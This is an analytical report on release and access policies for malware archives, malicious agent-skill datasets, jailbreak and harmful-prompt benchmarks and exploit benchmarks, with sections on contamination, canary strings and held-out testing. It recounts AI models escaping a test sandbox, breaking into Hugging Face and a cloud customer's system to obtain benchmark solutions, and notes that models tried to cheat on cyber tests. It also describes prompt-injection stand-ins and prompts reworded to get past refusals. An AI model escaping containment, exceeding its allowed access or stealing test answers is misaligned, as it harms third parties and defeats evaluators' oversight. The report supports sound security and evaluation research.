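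The main drawback is that researchers can use only the measurements the dataset's makers chose. Harang and Rudd (2020) point out in *SOREL-20M* that it is difficult to invent better features without the original files, or to test whether an attacker could change a real file to escape detection. Researchers also can't settle a doubtful label by examining the file. Joyce and colleagues partly make up for this by publishing code that downloads the original files for anyone with suitable access to VirusTotal.

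EMBER was meant to give malware research a common benchmark, as shared image collections had done for computer vision. Before EMBER, most datasets were private or contained only a few thousand files, so researchers could not compare detectors fairly. Joyce and colleagues count over 600 citations of EMBER from more than 350 institutions. In a sample of the citing papers, which they sorted with help from a language model, 36 percent were about defence and 18 percent about attacks on detectors or similar offensive work. Even a dataset with no working malware can therefore help people study how to evade detection, though researchers often do this to find weaknesses before criminals do.

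In 2020, the security companies Sophos and ReversingLabs released SOREL-20M, which has features for nearly 20 million Windows files and disarmed copies of the 9.9 million malicious ones. The copies are complete except for a change that stops them from running. Researchers can extract any feature from the copies and reuse them in new datasets. *Binary-30K* (2025) includes 365 of them, chosen to cover many kinds of malware, for researchers who analyse files without running them.

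Disarmed files are useless for testing detectors that run a program and watch what it does. Harang and Rudd also left the harmless files out of SOREL-20M because of possible copyright problems. Researchers can use the dataset to check how much malware a new feature helps catch, but they need harmless files from elsewhere to measure false alarms. Legal restrictions also prevent EMBER from sharing harmless files.

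Harang and Rudd argue that relying on commercial sources of malware creates a high barrier to entry, which leads many researchers to test on very small datasets. They add that companies train their products on tens to hundreds of millions of files, so results on a small public dataset may not carry over. Their paper doesn't discuss the risk that someone might make the disarmed files run again. Disarming is a reliable way to prevent accidents but weaker protection against a skilled attacker, who could also get live malware from vx-underground. SOREL-20M therefore probably added little for such an attacker.

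### The EICAR test file

The EICAR test file is a 68-byte program that CARO and EICAR, a European antivirus research group, designed so that people could test antivirus software safely. It has never contained an attack, but antivirus products are built to treat it as a virus.

An office administrator can email the test file to a colleague to check that the scanner is on, inspects attachments and raises an alert. If the scanner misses the file, it is probably switched off or badly set up. Passing the test doesn't show that the scanner is good at catching malware, since a product that recognised only this file would also pass.

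Inert stand-ins can show somewhat more about AI agents. Suppose a tester plants an instruction in a web page telling any agent that reads it to create an empty file called "test". An agent that does so has followed a stranger's instruction instead of its user's, which is a weakness even though the result is harmless. But the same agent might refuse an instruction to send someone the user's passwords. The harmless version can therefore show that the agent is open to this type of attack, but not how often a serious attack would succeed.

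### Malicious packages

Collections of malicious open-source packages are the closest precedent for datasets of agent skills, since victims install both packages and skills from public registries. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) collects 174 packages that attackers used between 2015 and 2019, most of them from npm, the main registry for JavaScript.

Researchers building one malware collection had the names of 469 malicious packages but could find the code for only 174. Registries delete malicious packages after someone reports them, so the researchers had to search old mirrors, internet archives and other research collections. They recovered 90 percent of the Ruby packages, 29 percent of the npm packages and none of the 10 Java packages. This is a strong argument for keeping complete copies of malicious skills somewhere. If researchers save only the names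 and descriptions, others may be unable to study most of the skills a few years later.

The packages also resembled one another, as malicious skills do. Ohm and colleagues found that 157 of the 174 fell into 21 groups, within which packages shared code or depended on one another. About a third of the packages were droppers, which download the main attack from elsewhere, and that download may no longer exist.

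Ohm and colleagues hoped that others would use the collection to train detectors and compare defences. SAP's *Attacks on open source supply chains* (2020) says that "an open dataset accelerates the development" of countermeasures, but also that people must justify their request to get it, for unspecified "ethical reasons". According to Backstabbers' Knife Collection's *Unmasking Malicious Open Source Components*, applicants must write from an institutional email address and describe their research idea, and only people from "reputable organizations" get a reply.

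Since March 2023, the monitoring company Datadog has published a collection of malicious packages on GitHub under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy and redistribute it. According to Datadog's *malicious software packages dataset*, a person has checked every package. Other companies can use the collection without asking. SafeDep, which makes a package scanner, did so for its *Analysis of 5000+ Malicious Open Source Packages*.

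The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) collects reports that identify malicious packages, but not the packages themselves. Developers can use the reports to check whether a project depends on a known malicious package. But a commentator quoted in The Stack's *an opensource malicious packages repository is here* said the database could be invaluable for training AI detectors "if only they would also publish the actual malware".

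Of three groups that handle nearly the same material, one releases it openly, one shares it with people whose requests it approves, and one shares only reports. They probably weighed the same risks differently, since none had good evidence about how much harm an open collection causes.

### Evidence of misuse

The papers on EMBER2024, SOREL-20M and Backstabber's Knife Collection don't report any attack that used their data. This is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because none of the researchers looked for them.

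Cases of attackers using these archives would also be difficult to find. An archived sample is identical to the criminal's original, so investigators can't tell from the file where an attacker got it. An attacker who borrows only a technique may leave no trace of the source. Repository operators can see who downloaded a file but usually not what that person did with it, and people who misuse a collection have good reason to hide it. Criminals can also get malware from one another, so even proof that an attacker had used an archive wouldn't show that the archive had made the attack possible.

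When vx-underground received source code for ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, its founder hesitated to publish it for fear of helping "amateur criminal groups". Source code is more useful to such groups than a finished program because they can change it to suit their own attacks. But the founder also told Smilyanets that the code ends up on Telegram or criminal forums nine times out of ten anyway, so withholding it may mainly hurt legitimate researchers. This is a rough estimate from someone who favours openness. Even if it is right, vx-underground may be the first to make the code widely available in the remaining tenth of cases.

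Package collections would allow a better test for misuse. Ohm and colleagues recognised related packages by their shared code, so a researcher could look for code from Datadog's collection in packages that appeared after Datadog published it. A sudden rise in copies from unrelated accounts would suggest misuse but not prove it, because the original criminals also reuse their own code and often open new accounts.

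### Old malware and working prompts

Antivirus products usually detect the files in conventional malware archives before anyone can download them, a safeguard that most AI datasets lack. vx-underground has described sending new files to VirusTotal and keeping only those confirmed as malware. Joyce and colleagues labelled a file malicious only if at least five unrelated products detected it. Even the 6,315 evasive files in EMBER2024 met this standard when VirusTotal scanned them again at least a month later. The newest files in SOREL-20M were 20 months old when the dataset came out.

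Up-to-date antivirus software will probably block an old sample downloaded from a collection. This protection is limited, since many computers don't have such software and a skilled attacker can alter a file until scanners miss it. But altering the file takes some work, and the attacker has to test that the malware still runs.

Antivirus scanning offers much less protection against malicious skills than against conventional malware, as VirusTotal's poor results on MalSkillBench showed. An attacker can also reword a plain-English instruction in seconds, which changes its hash and may defeat a signature. Conventional malware loses more of its effectiveness with age than text-only skills or jailbreak prompts for open-weight models, which can keep working long after publication.

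AI researchers could still follow the malware archives' example. After reporting new attacks privately, they could retest them against current products before publishing. Attacks that those products block would be much like archived malware, so researchers could release them fairly freely. Attacks that still work are the most valuable for testing defences and the most dangerous to publish, so a team might share them only with people it has vetted.

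Substitutes for live samples will probably be less useful for skills than for Windows malware. A table of word counts would be enough to train the simple detectors in *Malicious SkillBench*, but the detectors built around language models need the original text. Hashes would work only if a repository kept the skills after marketplaces deleted them and controlled who could download them.

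## What have makers of AI safety datasets released, and what have they held back?

Research teams that collected malicious agent skills in 2026 differed on who could download them. Liu and colleagues restricted their files to approved researchers, while other teams posted similar files publicly. One of the public datasets includes the text of most of the skills that Liu and colleagues had restricted.

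### Malicious skills

Liu and colleagues made their labels public but not the skills. Anyone can download the labels for all 157 skills, which cover 632 separate problems, along with notes on what each skill hid from its users and the scripts that found and tested the skills. To get the skills themselves, a researcher has to meet four conditions:

- give an institutional affiliation and an academic or industry security email address that the team can verify
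- briefly describe the planned research
- promise not to pass the files on
- acknowledge the dataset's remediation status, meaning how far the registries have got with removing the skills.

The team reviews the requests and sends successful applicants a link that expires. In an earlier version of the paper, the team withheld the skills' web addresses and simply invited researchers who needed access to get in touch.

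Liu and colleagues wanted others to be able to check their work without "turning the artifact into a malware distribution channel". They argue that publishing the study gives attackers no new abilities, because attackers already use all the techniques in the collection. That argument is stronger for a description of the techniques than for 157 ready-made copies, which may be why they published the description and restricted the copies.

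The public scripts can't recreate the original collection. The registries have removed or delisted all 157 skills, and when the team checked again later in 2026, it found 12.6 times as many skills as in January. Anyone who wants to check the original labels therefore needs the restricted files.

The team also withheld the names of the people who published the skills, partly to avoid damaging someone's reputation by mistake. This looks wise, since Yang and colleagues later judged 34 of the 157 skills harmless.

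Restricting the files has less effect when an attack is written in plain English. The paper prints a few lines of the email-copying skill's instructions to show how it works, with a placeholder for the attacker's address. The researchers say they wrote their code examples to avoid providing working exploits, but a reader could put a real address into those lines and have most of an attack.

Etteib and colleagues reported the malicious skills they found to the marketplaces, then published them openly with labels and the passages where their detector located the attacks. They say such a dataset is needed because studies in this area are hard to reproduce and invented attacks make detection look too easy. They acknowledge that people could misuse the material, but argue that every malicious skill was already on a public marketplace, so the release "lowers defenders' access costs without meaningfully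 changing attackers'". That argument weakens as the marketplaces delete the reported skills.

Guo and colleagues posted MalSkillBench on GitHub, but they can't make the same argument for most of it. Only 703 of its 3,944 malicious skills came from a marketplace, and a language model wrote nearly all the others. The generated skills are new, though they reuse publicly available code from known malicious packages and text from published collections of jailbreak prompts.

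They justify publishing by saying that nobody could compare detectors properly. The security companies Snyk and Antiy had reported how many malicious skills they found but kept the samples, and Liu and colleagues' 157 samples were too few and too similar. An open benchmark solves this problem, but a restricted one might have solved much of it too, since fairly few people build detectors and they could apply for access.

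Malicious skills are easy to write, so an attacker would probably gain more from the variety in MalSkillBench than from any single skill. The skills cover 108 combinations of attack method, harmful behaviour and hiding place, so an attacker whose first attempt fails has many tested alternatives. Guo and colleagues also released their experimental results, which may show which detectors missed which skills.

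### The same skills on two sets of terms

Wang and colleagues built *Malicious SkillBench*, a separate project with a similar name, from 13 earlier datasets. They published the exact text of 9,735 of its 9,740 skills, and edited the other five before release because those contained sensitive credentials. The edits protect the credentials' owners but don't make the attacks safer. Anyone repeating the experiments will be using slightly different text for these five malicious skills, which is a minor drawback.

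The public text includes 153 of the skills that Liu and colleagues restricted. Liu and colleagues included no skill files in their public release, but they supplied the copies that Wang and colleagues used. The two papers share four authors.

As a result, anyone can read the main text of these skills without meeting any of the four conditions. The restricted archive also has the scripts that came with the skills, which *Malicious SkillBench* doesn't include, but most of the problems Liu and colleagues labelled were in the text. The exact text presumably includes any attackers' server addresses written in it, which Liu and colleagues had decided to withhold.

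Wang and colleagues carefully record where the text came from, but give no reason for dropping the conditions. One possible reason is that the registries had removed the skills by then. Removal protects people who might have installed the skills, but it doesn't hinder someone who wants to copy the attack.

They did the same with 33 skills from SkillLeakBench, a study of skills that expose users' credentials. That study's public release had also described the malicious skills without including them.

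The paper discusses examples of malicious skills but leaves out the commands, server addresses and other working details, which readers can find in the public dataset. This keeps attacks out of a document that many people will read casually, but it doesn't prevent much misuse, because the paper also gives the dataset's location.

Licences also affected what Wang and colleagues released. Nine of the 13 source datasets use the MIT or Apache licence, standard software licences that let anyone copy and share the material. SkillHarm requires only that users credit its makers, while SkillTrustBench also bans commercial use. MalSkillBench is for academic research only, and AgentTrap has no stated terms. Wang and colleagues publish the text of the skills they took from these four datasets, but not the complete packages.

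Some datasets were also smaller than their papers suggested. The paper on SkillTrojan, a method for hiding attacks in skills, reports more than 3,000 compromised skills, but Wang and colleagues found only three examples in its official repository, and only one of those was malicious. Another dataset was missing three of the 127 malicious skills it listed. The makers may have withheld the missing skills deliberately or not finished uploading them, and other researchers can't tell which unless the makers say.

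### Exploit benchmarks

CyberGym is open. Its download gives the code from before and after each fix, a description of the flaw, and the crash report.

ExploitGym omits Google's finished Linux exploits from its tasks. This protects the test more than the public, because the exploits are still available from Google.

Heldt and colleagues had a stronger reason to keep material private, because their five software environments included unfixed flaws that they had reported to the vendors. They withheld the code, the exploit instructions, the repairs and the full records of what the AI agents did. They released anonymised results and the scripts that calculate the paper's figures from them.

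They even replaced the names of the flaw types with labels such as "Group 1". This precaution may be justified, because Madhavapeddy's experience with cohttp suggests that a rough idea of a flaw can be enough for an AI agent to find an exploit.

Readers can use the public files to check the arithmetic, but not to rerun an attack or judge whether the scoring was fair. Many of the results are partial marks, and the detailed rules for awarding them are private. Heldt and colleagues therefore invite other researchers to request controlled access and offer to help them reproduce the whole study.

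The researchers also worry that publishing the tasks and solutions would cause contamination, so the need for secrecy would remain even after the vendors fixed the flaws. Contamination may be the only reason to keep one environment secret, because the researchers built it themselves and it doesn't correspond to a flaw in anyone's product.

The two reasons require different policies. The danger from a real flaw falls as users install the fix, so a team can set a date for publication. But a test item is useful only while models haven't seen the answer, so publishing the answer makes the item useless no matter how long the team waits.

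### Harmful prompts

The best-known lists of harmful requests have been public since 2023 and 2024. AdvBench, a list of 520 requests, came out in 2023 under the MIT licence with a study of automated jailbreaks. Many researchers have since reused it, so restricting it now would achieve little.

JailbreakBench (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) went further and published successful attacks, including the jailbreak prompts and the answers they produced. Its makers showed the material to leading AI companies before releasing it. They argued that the code for most of the attacks was already public, that people could find the same information with a search engine, and that developers could train models to resist the prompts.

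The search-engine argument was more convincing for the models of the time than it would be for today's, which can do much more than repeat what is on the web. The archive has probably become less dangerous, because its original prompts targeted models such as Vicuna and Llama 2, which people can still run but which are poor assistants by current standards. A similar archive for a strong open-weight model would be much riskier to release.

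SORRY-Bench (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) contains harmful requests in many categories, and users have to accept a licence agreement before downloading it. In 2025, the research organisation FAR.AI published ClearHarm, a list of 179 requests about subjects such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, without requiring users to accept an agreement first. ClearHarm covers more serious subjects, but its prompts are plain requests without answers, so a reader learns almost nothing from them.

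The most restrictive release of prompts is of material that was already public. In *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, Young and Moody (2026) combined requests from AdvBench and three other public collections. They wanted to separate requests for working malicious code from requests for information about attacks, because a model might refuse one and not the other. Five language models voted on each request, and the final set contains 1,554 requests for code.

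As of May 2026, Young and Moody planned to publish the labels and software openly but, as a precaution against misuse, to give the prompts only to genuine researchers who ask for them. It's hard to see what misuse this would prevent, since anyone can get the same requests from the original collections and could probably rebuild most of the set using the public labels and software.

One of the original collections, MalwareBench, also contains more dangerous material, 3,520 prompts reworded to get past refusals. Young and Moody report that this rewording lowered the refusal rate from about 61 percent to 40 percent. They took only the 320 plain requests because the rewording would have interfered with their measurements. The restricted dataset is therefore less useful to an attacker than MalwareBench, which is public.

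Copyright may be another reason to control access. Two of the four collections had no licence, so Young and Moody rely on fair use for research and promise to remove prompts within 30 days if the original makers object. They also planned to give the makers of all four collections 14 days' notice before opening access. If someone objects, a list of approved users would at least show who has copies, though Young and Moody don't give this as a reason.

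### Hazardous knowledge and agent tasks

WMDP, a 2024 test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, avoids asking directly for the most dangerous knowledge. Its questions cover related facts and earlier steps that someone with that knowledge would probably also know. Specialists helped Li, Pan and colleagues remove sensitive material before the team published the remaining 3,668 multiple-choice questions with their answers.

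As a result, anyone can use the test, but a high score is only indirect evidence that a model knows something dangerous. The test's biology questions are public, but researchers have to request the collection of biology texts that the team used to make models forget hazardous knowledge.

AgentHarm (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tests whether AI agents will carry out harmful tasks that take several steps, such as fraud. The agents use simulated tools, so the test doesn't harm anyone. AgentHarm released some of its 110 basic tasks and kept the rest private, mainly to protect the test. If a model does much better on the public tasks, it may have seen them in training. The private tasks aren't necessarily more dangerous than the public ones.

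### Comparing the terms

The table lists the main choices. "None" in the fourth column means people can download the material without approval, although a licence may limit what they do with it.

| Dataset | Kind of artifact | Public | Restricted or withheld | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 157 malicious skills | Labels and detection scripts | Skill files, on approved request | Avoid distributing malware |
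| Etteib and colleagues | Over 200 malicious and harmless skills | Skills, labels and location of attacks | None | Malicious skills were already public |
| MalSkillBench (Guo and colleagues) | 3,944 malicious skills | All the skills | None | Too few verified samples for comparing detectors |
| *Malicious SkillBench* (Wang and colleagues) | 9,740 malicious and harmless skills | Exact text of 9,735 | Exact text of 5; some complete packages | Exposed credentials; source licences |
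| CyberGym | 1,507 software flaws | Code, descriptions, crash reports and fixes | None for these materials | Flaws were already fixed |
| Heldt and colleagues | Exploits and repairs in five private environments | Anonymised results and analysis scripts | Code, exploit instructions, repairs and agent records | Unfixed flaws; contamination |
| JailbreakBench | Jailbreak prompts with answers | Prompts and answers | None | Attack methods were already public; useful for training |
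| SORRY-Bench | Harmful requests | Paper and software | Requests, after accepting terms | Unsafe content |
| ClearHarm | 179 harmful requests | All the requests | None | Other lists include ambiguous requests |
| Young and Moody | 1,554 requests for malicious code | Labels and software | Requests, on approval (planned) | Possible misuse |
| WMDP | Questions on hazardous topics | 3,668 questions with answers | Sensitive material; biology texts on request | Sensitive information |
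| AgentHarm | Harmful tasks for agents | Some of the tasks | The remaining tasks | Contamination |

Open release is common. *SafetyPrompts*, a review by Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, found 144 datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models. But it covered only open datasets, so it doesn't establish what share of all safety datasets are open. The 13 sources behind *Malicious SkillBench* have the same limitation, because Wang and colleagues chose them from public material. Both omit datasets that a company or government keeps entirely private.

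### Why the terms differ

Dataset makers have been most cautious when publication could have given someone a dangerous ability that they couldn't easily get elsewhere. Heldt and colleagues withheld exploits for unpatched flaws, and the WMDP team removed sensitive material about weapons.

For less severe material, the release terms don't reliably reflect the danger. Anyone can download the 3,214 attacks that Guo and colleagues wrote and tested, while Young and Moody want to approve each person who receives a list of requests that contain no attacks. If access depended on how much each dataset would help an attacker, the terms would probably be reversed.

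Prior availability doesn't explain the pattern either, because researchers draw opposite conclusions from it. Etteib and colleagues published their skills because the skills were already public. Liu and colleagues restricted the files even though they pointed out that attackers were using the techniques, and Young and Moody restricted prompts that anyone could already download. Teams tend to publish material if they ask whether attackers can get it somewhere, and to restrict it if they worry about making it easier to get.

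Publication venues probably have some influence on what researchers release. Liu and colleagues say they released their labels and scripts under the open-science policy of USENIX Security, a major security conference. They restricted access to the skills, so they could share most of their work without distributing malware. Their revised paper gives more detailed conditions for access, possibly because of pressure from reviewers, though they don't say so.

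The influence of habit is harder to prove but probably large. Researchers often put a dataset on GitHub under the MIT licence because that is how they publish software, and nothing in the licence prompts them to consider whether the files are dangerous. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI datasets, makers can require approval for access by changing a setting, so this is an easy precaution even for harmless data.

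The two releases of Liu and colleagues' skills suggest that how researchers release malicious files depends more on the circumstances than on a settled view of the risk. Four of the researchers worked on both projects. In a study of newly discovered attacks, they treated the files as malware that needed a controlled channel, but the same text was also included in a benchmark that combined thousands of skills from many sources to test detectors.

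## Do access restrictions work?

Dataset makers restrict access to keep working attacks from people who would use them and to prevent contamination, which happens when a test's questions or answers reach a model before the test and inflate its score. A restriction can serve one purpose well and the other badly.

Test items mostly end up in training data by accident, when developers' software copies large parts of the web. A login page that anyone can get past in a minute will stop most of that software, so a weak barrier can be enough to keep the items out of training data. The same page will stop hardly any attackers, because an attacker needs only one copy and may search hard for it.

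| Restriction | What a user has to do | Effect on attackers | Effect on contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click-through terms | Log in and accept conditions | Puts off a few | Stops most automated copying |
| Manual approval | Say who they are and what they plan to do | Stops people who won't apply or can't pass | Stops automated copying until someone reposts the files |
| Encryption with a public password | Type in the password | Almost none | Stops software that can't open the files |
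| Encryption with a private key | Get the key from the makers | Depends on who gets the key | Same as manual approval |
| Canary string | Nothing | None | Works only if developers filter for it |
| Held-out testing | Submit a model or detector for testing | Strong, because users never receive the items | Strong, unless items leak during testing |

### Terms, approval and encryption

Click-through terms, which SORRY-Bench uses, rely on honesty because nobody checks whether users intend to follow them. The terms may still put off people who don't want their account linked to a download of harmful material, and they give the dataset's makers a reason to revoke someone's access.

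With manual approval, a person reads each request. Liu and colleagues ask for an institutional email address, which suggests that a university or company knows the applicant and could discipline them. But a criminal with a stolen university account would look much like a genuine researcher. The reviewer also can't easily tell whether the planned research is real or see what the applicant later does with the files.

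Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can read it. VirusShare and MalwareBazaar publish their passwords, so their encryption prevents accidents but doesn't keep anyone out. If a dataset's makers give the key only to approved applicants and store it away from the hosting site, the files stay unreadable even if someone breaks into the site. An approval setting on the site doesn't protect against a break-in, because the site has readable copies. In both cases, the makers lose control of the files once a recipient has opened them.

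### How models see test items in advance

Contamination traditionally means that a benchmark was in the text a model first learned from, and *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) defines it this way. Developers search the training data for long runs of words that match the test, then delete what they find.

This search misses reworded questions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) measured how common these "semantic duplicates" are. The researchers' summary, *New paper on a long-shot I've been obsessed with for a year*, reports duplicates for every test item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 78 percent of the problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site.

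The researchers then trained models on 10,000 artificial duplicates to measure their effect. Scores rose by 22 percentage points on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, by 17 on MBPP, and by 12 on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Reworded copies helped as much as exact ones on MuSR, but less on the other two tests. The researchers call the work preliminary, and the models trained on more duplicates than a model would normally encounter by accident.

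An access gate can't prevent this kind of contamination, because the duplicates are in other people's documents. The problem is probably serious for tests built on known software flaws. Even if CyberGym had restricted its files, a model could still have learned about many of the same flaws from public patches and bug reports.

Models that can search the web may also find the answers during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes three levels of this. In the mildest, the search results include the benchmark's name or a question's identifier, which leads the model towards pages about the test instead of the subject. In the second, the model finds information about the question that narrows down the possible answers. In the worst, it finds the question with its correct answer and only has to copy the answer.

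Access restrictions are more useful against agents that search the web. Such an agent usually has no account on the hosting site, so even click-through terms will keep it from the original files, though not from copies posted elsewhere.

### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique run of characters that a test's makers put in their files and ask others to include when they quote the test. Developers can then remove every document containing the string before they train a model. If the trained model can reproduce the string, its training data included at least one such document.

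BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, popularised canary strings. According to *reasons to care about canary strings*, many later benchmarks included the BIG-bench string in their own so that a developer who had only heard of BIG-bench would filter out those benchmarks too.

It is unclear whether this has worked. The post reports that GPT-4 and two of Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models learned the BIG-bench string, as did Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in late 2025. It also reports that Google filters by the benchmark questions themselves instead of by canary strings. This should also catch copies that people posted without the string. It is a better method for well-known tests, but it works only for benchmarks the developer knows about and has a copy of.

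A model may recite a test's canary string without having seen the test, since the string also appears in blog posts about AI evaluation, or fail to recite it because someone removed the string from the copy it trained on. Canary strings are still worth adding because they take little effort, but they keep data out of training only if developers choose to filter for them.

In a collection of malicious skills, the string should go either in a separate file or in both the malicious skills and some harmless ones. If only the malicious skills contain it, a detector trained on the collection could learn to detect the string instead of the attack.

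### Held-out testing

MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, uses held-out testing for AILuminate, which measures how often a model gives unsafe answers in twelve hazard categories. The benchmark has over 24,000 prompts, split about evenly between a Practice set and an Official set. Anyone can download 1,200 prompts, a tenth of the Practice set, and ask MLCommons for the rest. MLCommons keeps the Official set private.

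A developer can use the practice prompts to find and fix problems, then ask MLCommons to run the official test. MLCommons gives the model the private prompts, grades the answers with its own software and reports the scores. It designed the two sets to be statistically equivalent, so if a model does much better on the practice prompts than on the private ones, its developer has probably trained it on the practice prompts, or on something very similar, without making it safer in general.

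The grading software has to stay private too. McGregor, Lu and colleagues explain in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) that a developer who had the software could run it on every answer from their model and block any it marked as unsafe. The model would then get a perfect safety score, even if the software had judged some answers wrongly.

McGregor and colleagues compared AILuminate with 25 other benchmarks in a project called BenchRisk. They listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead people and 196 precautions against them, then checked which precautions each benchmark's makers had taken. One of their five scores, longevity, covers risks that get worse over time, such as developers training on the test. A score of 0 means the makers have addressed none of the known risks, and the maximum is 100.

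For example, developers can game a test more easily if they can run it as often as they like. McGregor and colleagues rate the severity of this risk at 0.8 out of 1, and assume it will happen unless the test's makers try to prevent it. AILuminate's makers limit on-demand testing, which the researchers estimate makes the problem 70 percent less likely. The remaining risk is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so AILuminate earns 0.56 of the 0.8 points available. WinoGrande, a public test of common-sense reasoning, earns none because anyone can run it at any time.

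AILuminate scored 75 for longevity. The private version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles used in competitions, scored 52, while the public version scored 9. Of the 24 benchmarks other than AILuminate and the private ARC-AGI, 20 scored 11 or less, including six that scored 0. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) bases its claim that most public benchmarks have "near-zero longevity" on these scores.

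BenchRisk counts precautions, although the phrase suggests it measures how fast benchmarks degrade. Makers earn points for keeping items private, so public benchmarks were bound to score badly. Experts estimated the severities and likelihoods, and five people who separately scored the same benchmark agreed only moderately. At least one member of the BenchRisk team had also worked on AILuminate.

McGregor and colleagues looked at how quickly models improved on seven of the benchmarks. Progress was slowest on the private ARC-AGI puzzles, from 2019 to mid-2024. They say seven is far too few to draw conclusions from, and the puzzles may have been harder for the models of the time. The case for private test items therefore rests mostly on the evidence that contamination raises scores.

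### What outsiders can't check

Held-out testing makes it hard for anyone else to check the results. Maple and colleagues put 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first in plain form and then rewritten with jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.1 percent to 18.7 percent. The researchers published these averages, their scoring rules and the error rates of their grading software. They withheld the prompts, the code and the names of the specific techniques to prevent misuse and to stop developers from training against the test.

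Three of the larger models unexpectedly gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreak prompts than to the plain requests. These models may really resist jailbreaks, or they may have misinterpreted the rewritten requests. The grading software may also have made mistakes, since language models used as judges tended to mark safe answers as unsafe. Outsiders would need the prompts and answers to find out which explanation is right.

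MLCommons keeps the full records and lets authorised auditors and trusted researchers see them. This is a reasonable compromise, but the only outside check that Maple and colleagues describe is a member organisation's review of the attack code. A review by someone with no connection to MLCommons would be more convincing.

Test items can also leak during testing. To test a hosted model, an evaluator has to send the prompts to the developer's servers, where the developer could record them. The evaluator can ask the developer not to record them, or replace the prompts regularly, but can't be certain a set is still secret after its first use. Evaluators can avoid this risk with an open-weight model by running it on their own machines.

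Held-out testing also doesn't help people who need examples to learn from. A company can send its skill detector to an evaluator and get back a score, but it can't train the detector on attacks it never sees or find out why the detector missed some of them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a test. Hugging Face hosts a large share of public and gated AI datasets, so the break-in is also evidence of how well a host can protect files that its users have restricted.

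OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, could attack software. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block such work, and the test environment wasn't supposed to give the models internet access. Without being told to, the models found a way out of the environment, guessed that Hugging Face might have solutions to ExploitGym, and broke in to get them, according to OpenAI (2026).

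The main dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published later and from the two companies' announcements:

- 8 July: the models begin to get around the controls on internet access.
- 11 to 13 July: they break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an AI agent of unknown origin.
- 19 July: OpenAI notices suspicious activity on its own network.
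- 20 July: OpenAI connects this with the intrusion and informs Hugging Face.
- 21 July: OpenAI announces that its models were responsible.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. OpenAI didn't notice anything suspicious until six days after it ended, and says that, in hindsight, some earlier signals could have led it to respond sooner.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary of a technical timeline that Hugging Face published on 27 July. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions that the models took between 9 and 13 July. The models reached only five customer datasets, whose names and files "suggest a connection" to the challenges and solutions of ExploitGym and CyberGym. The models also read some records of searches on Hugging Face's dataset server.

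Hugging Face seems to have changed this sentence after publication. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), from 29 July, quotes a firmer version that described the five datasets as containing the challenge solutions. OpenAI also described the models as obtaining solutions in its first statement. In all these accounts, the models reached material related to the test, but the later wording makes it less certain that the datasets contained correct answers. The datasets can't have included a complete official answer key, because ExploitGym's makers never had a working exploit for every task.

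The models also accessed a system belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. A source told Axios that the system was connected to CyberGym, whose developers also created ExploitGym. Modal's technology chief said the customer had left the system open to the internet and that Modal's platform was unaffected.

Approval settings offer no protection in a case like this, because they only control what a website gives its visitors, and someone who takes over the servers behind it can bypass them. Encryption would have helped if the owners had kept the keys elsewhere, and so would storing the solutions on a machine with no internet connection. ExploitGym had already removed finished exploits from its tasks, which left less to steal.

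Gates still have some use. The attackers included one of the most capable models at the time, with its safeguards off and a great deal of computing power. Few criminals had anything similar in July 2026, although more will as open-weight models improve. Hugging Face also found no sign that the models had accessed any other customer's datasets, so this was not a mass theft of gated files.

The more immediate problem for evaluators is that a model may try to steal the answers while taking a test. According to Axios, Britain's AI Security Institute reported in July that every model it had tested tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests at least some of the time. Contamination used to be mostly accidental and to happen before the test, but evaluators now also have to watch what the model does during the test and assume that it may get past a barrier that would stop most people.

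After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype, stopped its researchers from using it, and introduced stricter controls that slowed its research. It also asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour. Hugging Face closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It advised all its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

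On 23 July, two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which names the incident as an example of the danger. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the draft is dated 13 July, before Hugging Face announced anything, so the incident wasn't the reason for the bill.

### Restrictions that stop defenders

Hugging Face's investigators ran into a different kind of restriction when they tried to use AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first sent the data to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the data was full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

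The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. With its help, they did in hours what would usually have taken days. Because they ran the model on their own machines, the attack data and the stolen credentials in it never left the company.

The safeguards therefore delayed the defenders, while OpenAI had removed safeguards from the attacking models. Hugging Face says this isn't an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advises other companies to have a capable model of their own ready before they need it. That advice is harder for small organisations to follow, since they may lack the hardware or staff to run one.

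After the intrusion was over, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives approved defenders fuller use of its models for security work. Approval schemes work much better for defenders who apply before an emergency, but many won't know in advance that they will need access.

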